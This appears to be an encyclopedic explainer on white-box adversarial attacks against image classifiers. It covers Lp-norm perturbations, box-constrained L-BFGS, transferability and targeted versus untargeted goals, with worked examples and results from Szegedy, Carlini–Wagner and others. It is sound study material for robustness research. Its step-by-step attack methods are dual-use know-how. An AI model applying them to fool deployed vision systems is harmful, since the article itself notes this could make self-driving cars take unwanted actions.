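# Optimisation-based adversarial examples and white-box attacks on image classifiers

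## Classifiers, gradients and the smallest change that alters a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, a network labels a photograph correctly but gives a different label to an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep image classifiers in 2013. They made their examples by solving an optimisation problem to find the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

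That search matters to both attackers and defenders. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warned that an attacker could use adversarial examples to make a self-driving car take unwanted actions. Someone testing a classifier can use the size of the smallest successful change to measure how robust the classifier is at that image, with a larger size meaning greater robustness.

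### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture h pixels high and w pixels wide becomes a vector x with h × w entries. A colour picture has three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually scale every entry to lie between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 entries. Many image files store each entry in 8 bits, so the smallest change they can record on this scale is 1/255, or about 0.004.

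The network uses these numbers to compute one score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written Z(x), and the class with the highest logit is the label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the logits and the probabilities always give the same label.

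Training also needs a single number for how wrong the network is on an image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the first class above is correct and 2.41 if the third is. An algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

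Grosse and Ba point out in *Optimizing the Input*, a University of Toronto lecture, that the computation behind the weight gradients can also supply the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which ordinary training never uses. An attacker holds the weights fixed and carries the chain rule past the first layer to the pixels. In the three-class example, where the first class is correct, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss rises when the correct logit falls or another logit rises. Backpropagation converts these three numbers into a vector that gives the loss's rate of change with respect to each pixel value.

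Computing this input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the loss, much as a training step lowers it by changing the weights. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's architecture and weights.

### How large is a perturbation?

The change to the image is the perturbation, δ, and the altered image is x + δ. (Early papers write r for δ.) The altered image is an adversarial example if δ is small, if every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, and if the label is wrong. The second condition is the box constraint. The first needs a measure of size, and most work takes it from the family of Lp norms:

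‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four members of the family recur in the literature. For the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) they give these values:

- L0 counts the coordinates that change, here 2. It is a norm by courtesy only, since the formula does not work at p = 0. On colour images Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, however many of a pixel's three values change.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, here 0.7.
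- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, here 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change, here 0.4.

The size of a perturbation is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated. If an attacker shifts every entry of a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255, the L∞ size is 0.031, the L2 size is 1.74 and the L1 size is about 96.

These norms stand in for human perception, but Carlini and Wagner concede that none matches it perfectly. In a small study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants flagged 84% of one attack's images as perturbed and only about 30% of another's, although both attacks had the same numerical budget.

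### Two problems an attacker can pose

With a measure of size in hand, an attacker can fix the error and minimise the perturbation, or fix the size of the perturbation and maximise the damage. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the minimum-norm problem for an image x with correct label y:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to: the label of x + δ is not y, and x + δ stays in [0,1]ⁿ

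The fixed-budget problem sets a maximum size ε in advance. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, give its usual form, to which the box constraint is added here:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x + δ stays in [0,1]ⁿ

In the Purdue University lecture *Adversarial Attack*, Chan (2020) calls the two problems "minimum distance" and "maximum loss" attacks and treats them as equivalent once the attacker sets the budget to match. However, an exact solution to the minimum-distance problem shows which values of the budget ε allow a successful attack, while an exact solution to the maximum-loss problem shows only whether the chosen value does. For example, if the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.1, no budget below 0.1 is enough and every budget above it is.

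In the fixed-budget problem, a high loss does not always mean a wrong label. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. A loss above 2.30 means that it has less than a tenth, so some other class must score higher. Between those values the label may be right or wrong. Chan therefore maximises a gap between class scores, whose sign shows directly whether the label is right.

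### A classifier with two pixels

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to solve by hand. Let g(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ be the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so the label is A when g is positive and B when it is negative. The image x = (0.5, 0.5) has g = 0.5, so its label is A. The label changes along the line 4x₁ = 3x₂, where g = 0. The gradient of g is (4, −3) at every point, and a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes g by 4δ₁ − 3δ₂. The attacker needs a change of −0.5 to reach the line.

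Many perturbations achieve this, and the best one depends on the norm.

| What the attacker minimises | Perturbation δ | Altered image | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (one coordinate changes) | (−0.125, 0) | (0.375, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| L2 | (−0.08, +0.06) | (0.42, 0.56) | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| L∞ | (−0.071, +0.071) | (0.429, 0.571) | 0.143 | 0.101 | 0.071 |

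Under L2, the shortest path to the line is perpendicular to it and runs along the gradient. The gradient's length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the distance is 0.5/5 = 0.1. L∞ measures only the largest change to any coordinate, so both coordinates move by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers g. Moving both by one unit lowers g by 4 + 3 = 7, so the distance is 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, so the smallest change moves only the coordinate with the largest weight, and the distance is 0.5/4 = 0.125. This also minimises L0, which counts the changed coordinates, but so does raising x₂ alone by 0.167.

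All three perturbations stop exactly on the line, where the two classes tie, so a real attack has to go slightly past it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to do this.

One rule covers all of these cases except L0. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) shows that, for a linear score g(x) with weight vector w, the smallest Lp distance to the boundary is |g(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of Lp size s can change the score by at most s times the Lq norm of w, so a perturbation smaller than this distance cannot reach the boundary.

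The perturbation that attains the bound changes each coordinate in proportion to |wᵢ| to the power q − 1. In the example, the ratio of the first coordinate's change to the second's is 4 to 3 under L2, 16 to 9 under L1.5 and 1 to 1 under L∞. As p falls towards 1, the second coordinate's share of the change approaches zero.

The same pattern appears in real networks. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, show perturbations against VGG-19, a large image classifier, that cover nearly all pixels when p is large and concentrate on a few when p is near 1. Duhme and colleagues measured the effect for p between 1 and 2 on nine networks and four image datasets. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly, though the best value varied with the network and dataset.

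The L2 formula ignores the box constraint. This makes no difference at (0.5, 0.5), but at (1, 1), where g = 1, the formula gives a perturbation of length 0.2 that would raise x₂ to 1.12, which is not a valid pixel value. The attacker has to lower x₁ alone, by 0.25.

The fixed-budget problem is also easy to solve for this classifier. With an L∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation is (−ε, +ε), which lowers g by 7ε. A budget of 0.05 lowers g to 0.15 and leaves the label unchanged, but a budget of 0.1 lowers g to −0.2 and changes the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this solution to explain why such faint perturbations can change the labels of large images. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, but no pixel changes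 by more than ε.

An attacker who can compute a gradient has little reason to use random noise, which is far less efficient because most of its effects on the score cancel out. Franceschi and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with d inputs and randomly chosen weights, random noise typically has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of order √d, in any ℓp norm with p above 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

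### Why a deep network needs a search

The two-pixel solution depends on the gradient being the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point and the boundary between labels is curved, so the gradient at x describes the score only near x.

A one-pixel example shows the consequence. If the score is u² − 0.04, the boundary is at u = 0.2, which is 0.3 away from a starting point of u = 0.5. The score at the starting point is 0.21 and the slope is 1, so the linear formula puts the boundary only 0.21 away, at u = 0.29. The score there is still 0.044, and the label has not changed. An attacker can get closer by applying the formula repeatedly, recomputing the slope each time. The second step reaches 0.214 and the third reaches 0.2005.

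With thousands of pixels, the search can also end in the wrong place, because the boundary surrounds the image on many sides and following the gradient may not lead to the nearest part of it. Franceschi and colleagues extended their linear analysis to curved boundaries that are nearly flat close to the image, replacing w with the gradient at the nearest boundary point, but that point is what the attacker is trying to find. Scionis and colleagues state that the minimum-norm problem for such models has no closed-form solution, so attackers rely on iterative methods that refine a perturbation step by step.

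The size of any successful perturbation these methods find is an upper bound on the true minimum. In the two-pixel classifier, lowering x₁ by 0.2 reduces the score to −0.3 and changes the label, which proves that the smallest L2 perturbation is no larger than 0.2. The true minimum is 0.1, but the attack's success doesn't show that. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, since a better search might have succeeded. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the label. Hölder's inequality gives this proof for a linear score. For neural networks, Carlini and Wagner judged such proofs sound in principle but much harder to carry out than attacks.

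An attack can only overestimate the minimum perturbation, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three attacks on a small network that reads handwritten digits, dividing the L2 length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaging the results. Their own method gave 0.20, the method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 0.25, and a one-step method that shifts every pixel by the same amount gave 1.0. The one-step result is higher partly because that method suits L∞ and the comparison used L2. Even 0.20 may be too high, because the method that produced it is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

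## The first method: box-constrained L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues published their search method in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. ICLR (2024), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

For an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a label l chosen by the attacker, the paper poses this problem:

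minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to: f(x + δ) = l, and x + δ stays in [0,1]ᵐ

The minimum-norm problem in the previous section allowed any wrong label, but this one requires a specific label l, which makes the geometry simpler. For a linear classifier, the images with label l form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The region of images with any wrong label generally isn't convex. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, point out that this makes the any-label problem non-convex even when the model is linear.

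### Replacing the label with a loss

Standard solvers improve a solution by following slopes, but a label has no useful slope because it stays the same as the pixels change and then switches abruptly at the boundary. In the two-pixel classifier, the image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of g = 0.5, and the label changes from A to B at g = 0. Lowering g to 0.4 brings the image closer to class B, but the label is still A, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

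Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label constraint with a penalty, which is a term in the objective that falls as the image gets closer to the target class:

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, l), subject to: x + δ stays in [0,1]ᵐ

The loss is the training loss, with the target label in place of the correct one. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) gives two reasons why it is suitable: it is never negative, and it measures the gap between the network's output and the target in the same way as training does. In the two-pixel example with target B, lowering g from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the loss from 0.97 to 0.91, which gives the solver a measure of its progress.

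The penalty constant c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a larger c favours a smaller perturbation over a more confident prediction of the target. The box constraint remains an explicit constraint because some solvers can handle bounds on each variable directly.

### What c does to the answer

The two-pixel example shows how the choice of c determines the result. With B as the target, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + eᵍ), also known as the logistic loss. The most efficient perturbation runs along the gradient, and one of length s lowers g to 0.5 − 5s. The solver therefore minimises

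c·s + ln(1 + e^(0.5 − 5s))

Making s slightly longer adds c per unit of length to the first term and takes away 5 times the probability of class A from the second. The two balance when the probability of A is c/5, which gives

s = [0.5 + ln((5 − c)/c)] / 5

| c (multiplies the perturbation's size) | L2 size of the perturbation | Probability of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.8 | B |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.6 | B |
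| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | tie |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | A (the attack fails) |

Above c = 3.11, even the first small step costs more than it saves, and the solver leaves the image unchanged.

The true minimum is 0.1, so the best c is the largest one that succeeds, just below 2.5. Smaller values also produce the label B but move the image further than necessary. At c = 1 the perturbation is nearly four times as long as it needs to be. As c approaches zero, the perturbation's size matters less and the solution moves to the corner of the box at (0, 1), which is 0.71 away.

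The paper describes searching for "the minimum c > 0" that gives the target label. Taken literally, this doesn't work in the example, because every positive c below 2.5 succeeds and smaller values give worse results. The wording fits an objective in which the constant multiplies the loss. Dividing the original objective by c gives one of this form, ‖δ‖₂ + C·loss with C = 1/c, and leaves the solution unchanged. The four rows of the table then have C = 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33, and the best C is the smallest that succeeds. Tabacof and Valle use this convention and look for the lowest C that works.

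Two surveys repeat the confusion. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, multiply the perturbation term by c but still look for the smallest c. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, also multiply the perturbation term by c, and describe raising c until the attack succeeds. Someone who started at c = 3 in the two-pixel example and kept raising c would never find an adversarial example.

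Values of c from different papers are also hard to compare because Carlini and Wagner restate the method with the squared L2 size instead of the size itself. In the example, squaring raises the critical c from 2.5 to 12.5, although the perturbation is still 0.1. Squaring also helps the solver, because the plain L2 size has no gradient at δ = 0, where a search would naturally start.

### Searching for the constant

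An attacker can't calculate the best constant for a deep network in advance, so the method solves the penalised problem repeatedly with different values. Tabacof and Valle give an algorithm for this search. It starts with a very small value of C, the constant that multiplies the loss, and doubles C until the attack succeeds. It then bisects, repeatedly trying the midpoint between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed, until the two are close together.

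In the two-pixel example, a search that starts at C = 0.125 and keeps doubling C first succeeds at C = 0.5, with a perturbation of 0.181. Bisection between 0 and 0.5 then fails at 0.25 and 0.375, but succeeds at 0.4375 with a perturbation of 0.134 and at 0.406 with one of 0.106. Further trials bring the result closer to 0.1.

To save time, Tabacof and Valle start each trial from the best perturbation found so far and limit the solver to 150 iterations per trial. Ten trials could still take 1,500 iterations for a single image, and each iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network.

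### What L-BFGS does inside each trial

Gradient descent moves downhill, but the gradient alone isn't enough to determine how far to go. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, helps. Suppose a function of one variable has a slope of −3 at 0 and −1 at 0.1. The slope is rising by 20 per unit, so it should reach zero, where the function is lowest, after another 0.05.

The full curvature of a function of many variables is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. OverFeat, an image classifier that Tabacof and Valle attacked, takes 146,523 input values, so the Hessian would have about 21 billion entries.

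L-BFGS, short for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, estimates the curvature from gradients it has already computed. After each step it stores the change in the variables and the change in the gradient as a pair of vectors, keeping only the most recent pairs. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, which for OverFeat comes to about 4.4 million numbers. The algorithm uses these pairs to turn the gradient into a better search direction without writing out the full matrix of curvature estimates.

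A line search then decides how far to move in that direction. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version that tries the full step first and accepts a step only if it meets two conditions. The objective must fall by at least a set fraction of the decrease expected from the initial slope, which rules out steps that reduce it too little for their length. The slope along the direction must also have flattened enough, which rules out steps that are too short.

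Ordinary L-BFGS has no way to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, describe a version that does, known as L-BFGS-B, and this is the solver Tabacof and Valle used. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Build a quadratic model of the objective from the current gradient and the stored pairs.
2. Follow the steepest downhill path, holding each variable at its bound once it gets there, until the model reaches its first minimum along the path.
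3. Fix the variables that are at a bound at that point and minimise the model over the others, cutting the move short if it would leave the box.
4. Run a line search towards the result, compute the new gradient and update the stored pairs.

The work per iteration grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. At the point (1, 1) in the two-pixel example, the algorithm holds x₂ at its maximum and moves only x₁, which is the correct solution there. Bounds matter a great deal for handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues note that almost every pixel in the standard dataset is close to 0 or 1, so it has room to move in only one direction.

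### When the answer is exact

Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, and Akhtar and Mian repeat the claim. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest point overall.

Suppose δ* minimises c‖δ‖₂ + loss for some c. Any smaller perturbation must have a higher loss, since otherwise it would have a lower total. So δ* is the smallest perturbation that reaches its level of loss. With two classes, the label changes when the loss drops below ln 2, or about 0.69. Convexity ensures that some c brings the loss exactly to that level, and that a local solver finds the true minimum for that c. The solution is then the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

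Neither guarantee holds for a neural network. The solver may stop in a local dip, and the smallest successful perturbation may not be the best choice for any value of c. Suppose an attacker has only three options:

| L2 size of the perturbation | Loss | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | no |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | yes |

The perturbation of size 0.20 is the right answer. It has a lower total than leaving the image unchanged only if c is below 6.6, and a lower total than the perturbation of size 0.25 only if c is above 13.2. No value of c satisfies both conditions, so even a perfect solver and a perfect search over c would return the perturbation of size 0.25.

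The claim of exactness may also fail when there are more than two classes, even for a linear classifier with a convex loss. The cross-entropy loss then depends on every class's score, so the solver can reduce it by lowering the score of a third class that is not competing for the label. The resulting perturbation can be larger than the smallest one that reaches the target. Carlini and Wagner later tested other objectives that track the classifier's chosen label more closely.

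### How small the perturbations were

Szegedy and colleagues ran most of their measurements on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They attacked three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers each, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. The linear classifiers differed in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

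The paper measures distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so the L2 norm of the change is 28 times the distortion.

| Model | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
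| Network, 100 units per hidden layer | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, 200 units per hidden layer | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

These perturbations reduced each model's accuracy to zero. The two networks made far fewer errors on unaltered digits than the linear classifier with weak weight decay, but were about as easy to fool. The linear classifier with strong weight decay needed the largest perturbations, though it misclassified a fifth of unaltered digits. All three linear models had adversarial examples, so the effect does not require depth.

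The changes were much fainter on photographs. For AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, less than two steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. AlexNet labels every altered photograph in the paper's printed examples an ostrich. The examples were chosen at random, according to the paper. The attack also worked on a car detector built on features that another large network had learned from YouTube images.

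The difference in distortion between digits and photographs is partly due to image size. If AlexNet's distortion is an average over 150,528 input values, its L2 size is about 2.5, which is within the range for MNIST. The attacker then spreads a similar total change over 192 times as many values. Tabacof and Valle also found that perturbations were larger and more visible on MNIST than on ImageNet.

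Random noise had to be far stronger than adversarial perturbations to do comparable damage. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. This difference in strength is broadly in line with the √d rule for linear classifiers described earlier, which gives a factor of about 28 for 784 pixels.

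### Fooling a model the attacker never used

The researchers then tested each model on the adversarial digits made for the others. An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and also fools another. Each row below is a set of altered digits, and each column gives one model's error rate on them.

| Digits altered to fool | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | Network 100 | Network 200 | Autoencoder |
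|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Network 100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network 200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 5% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

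Adversarial digits transferred between models, but at uneven rates. The 100-unit network misread 20.3% of the digits altered to fool the 200-unit network, though it made no errors under stronger random noise. The 200-unit network misread only 6.6% of the digits altered to fool the 100-unit network. The linear classifier with strong weight decay misread 21% to 25% of the digits altered to fool other models, only slightly more than the 18.3% it misread under noise.

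Digits made to fool that same classifier also fooled the other models most often. They had the largest perturbations too, at 0.14 against 0.058 for the 100-unit network, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the source model or the perturbation size was responsible.

All of these models learned from the same images, which might explain why they shared mistakes. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks P and Q on one half and network R on the other. P and R shared an architecture with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while Q had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The researchers attacked the test images, then enlarged the perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 and repeated the comparison.

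| Digits altered to fool | Error of P | Error of Q | Error of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, original size | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| P, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Q, original size | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Q, enlarged | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| R, original size | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| R, enlarged | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

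At their original size, the perturbations transferred only weakly between networks that shared no training images, causing error rates of 5% to 8%, compared with about 2% for noise. Enlarging them raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same strength still caused error rates below 3%. One would expect this because a search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary of the model under attack, so another model with a slightly different boundary may still classify the digit correctly. Going further in the same direction often crosses both boundaries.

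### Pockets in the space of images

These results raised the question of why networks that classify new images well fail on images that look almost identical. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the manifold that the network represents. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes a manifold as a set of connected points that a small number of dimensions can approximate well. Images of one digit, for example, might vary mainly in slant, thickness and position, even though each has 784 pixels. Under Szegedy and colleagues' proposal, random sampling around an image almost never lands in a pocket, so ordinary tests miss the pockets, but an optimiser can find one near almost any image.

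The paper also suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet close to every image, as rational numbers are among the real numbers. The comparison can't be exact, because a network's scores change continuously with the pixels. If the wrong class is strictly ahead at one point, it is also ahead at every point sufficiently close by. Each such example therefore sits in a region with some volume, whereas the rational numbers don't fill any interval, since there are irrational numbers between any two of them.

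Tabacof and Valle tested how large these regions are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and added random noise to each image 100 times at every noise level. Only noise considerably stronger than the original perturbations moved all the images out of the adversarial regions, so adversarial images are not isolated points. The areas around the original images were even more stable. Tabacof and Valle argue that the size of the adversarial regions helps explain transfer, since a larger region can lie on the wrong side of several slightly different boundaries.

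Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network. They calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input and found that even the first layer could magnify it. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in his November 2014 slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, that the calculation gives only an upper bound, and that the bound describes the network as a whole rather than its behaviour near a particular image.

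Shalizi suggested that the networks were doing what they had been trained to do. Even ten million training images leave large gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and a network can perform well on images like those in the training set without behaving smoothly within the gaps. Goodfellow and colleagues later offered a different explanation, based on the networks' largely linear behaviour.

### The first training on adversarial examples

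If the pockets were gaps in what the network had learned, adversarial examples might be useful training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new examples generated against the current network.

The network's test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On 10,000 test digits, that is about 40 fewer errors than with weight decay alone and about 10 fewer than with dropout.

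Training on adversarial examples improved the network only when the researchers made them for the outputs of each layer, as well as for the input image, and used them to train the layers above. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose outputs have a fixed range. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that when units have no upper limit, training with hidden-layer perturbations made the activations so large that the perturbations no longer mattered. For these networks, it was usually better to perturb the input alone.

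The 1.2% figure measures errors on ordinary digits, so it doesn't show whether the trained network had become harder to attack. Shalizi asked in his 2014 slides whether the training had removed the adversarial examples or only moved them.

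## Targeted and untargeted goals

Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack, in which they chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the classifier output it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label except the correct one.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call a targeted attack "error-specific" and an untargeted one "error-generic". They avoid the word "targeted" here because security researchers already used it for an attack on a particular user or service, as opposed to an "indiscriminate" attack on any of them. For example, an attack that makes a face-recognition system mistake one particular employee for anybody else is targeted in the older sense but untargeted in the usual sense for image classifiers.

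### Both goals as constraints and losses

Let y be the correct label and t the wrong label that a targeted attacker wants. Each goal constrains the label the classifier assigns to x + δ, and the attacker can replace that constraint with a loss in two common ways.

| Goal | Constraint | Using cross-entropy | Using logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | the label of x + δ is t | lower loss(x + δ, t) | raise Z_t minus the highest other logit above 0 |
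| Untargeted | the label of x + δ is not y | raise loss(x + δ, y) | raise the highest wrong logit minus Z_y above 0 |

Lowering the cross-entropy loss for the target class t raises the logit of t and lowers all the others, with the most likely classes lowered most. Raising the loss for the true class y raises the logits of the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. An untargeted attacker doesn't choose a class, but the loss favours wrong classes to which the network already assigns high probability.

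The cross-entropy loss for t can't fall below zero, so little can be gained once the network is confident in t, whereas the loss for y has no upper limit. An untargeted attacker who maximises the loss for y can therefore keep increasing it by lowering the probability of y long after the label has changed. In a search for the smallest perturbation, this makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

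The sign of each logit version shows whether the attack has succeeded, as with the gap between class scores that Chan maximises. The untargeted version is often called the margin loss. A simpler targeted loss, Z_t − Z_y, compares the target only with the correct class. If it is positive, the label can't be y, but it might be a third class that scores higher than both. This is enough for counting errors, but not for an attacker who needs t.

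### The nearest wrong class

Any image with a wrong label has one particular wrong label. The region that an untargeted attacker wants to reach is therefore the regions of all the wrong classes put together, and its nearest point is the nearest point of whichever class comes closest. If d(t) is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces label t, then

smallest untargeted perturbation = the minimum of d(t) over all classes t other than y

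An attacker can solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner describe an ordinary untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of doing this. Running every targeted attack gives an exact answer for a linear classifier, where each class's region is convex. For a deep network, it gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

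The drawback is that the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Ten classes require 9 searches, and ImageNet's standard set of 1,000 classes requires 999. If each search takes 1,500 iterations, as ten trials of the L-BFGS method could, a single image requires about 1.5 million iterations.

It is tempting to save time by attacking only the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. A linear classifier with three classes shows why this can fail. Suppose an image at (0.4, 0.4) has logits of 2.0 for the correct class A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C, and that a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the gaps as follows:

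Z_B − Z_A = −0.5 + δ₁

Z_C − Z_A = −1.5 + 5δ₂

B's weights differ from A's by the vector (1, 0), which has length 1, and C's differ from A's by (0, 5), which has length 5. The two vectors are perpendicular, so moving straight towards one class doesn't change the other's gap to A.

| Target | Logit gap to close | Length of the weight difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
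| C | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 |

The score gap to the predicted class is three times as large for C as for B, but it closes five times as fast per unit of perturbation, so C is the nearer class. The smallest untargeted perturbation is (0, 0.3), and an attacker who targeted B, the runner-up, would need one two-thirds larger.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, give the general rule for linear classifiers: divide each wrong class's logit gap by the length of its weight difference from the correct class, and pick the class with the smallest result. They compare the gap to a distance and the length to a speed. (The lemma as printed leaves out the bias terms and reverses a sign, but the rule holds with both corrected.)

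For classes further away, the same division can give too small a distance, because a third class may already score higher than both t and y at the point where their scores are equal. This can't happen for the nearest class, since any class scoring higher than y at that point would have passed y's score even closer to the image.

### How much the choice of target matters

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of the target by choosing it in three ways. The best case is the wrong class that turns out to be easiest to reach, the worst case is the hardest, and the average case is a wrong class picked at random. The best case is thus an untargeted attack run as a series of targeted ones. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, along with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their L2 attack, which minimises a penalty built from the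 logits, succeeded every time, with these average perturbation sizes:

| Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target class needed about twice the perturbation of the easiest on MNIST, three times on CIFAR-10 and seven times on ImageNet. The gap was much wider when the attack minimised the number of changed pixels. On ImageNet, that number rose from 48 for the easiest target to 5,200 for the hardest, out of about 89,000 in the image.

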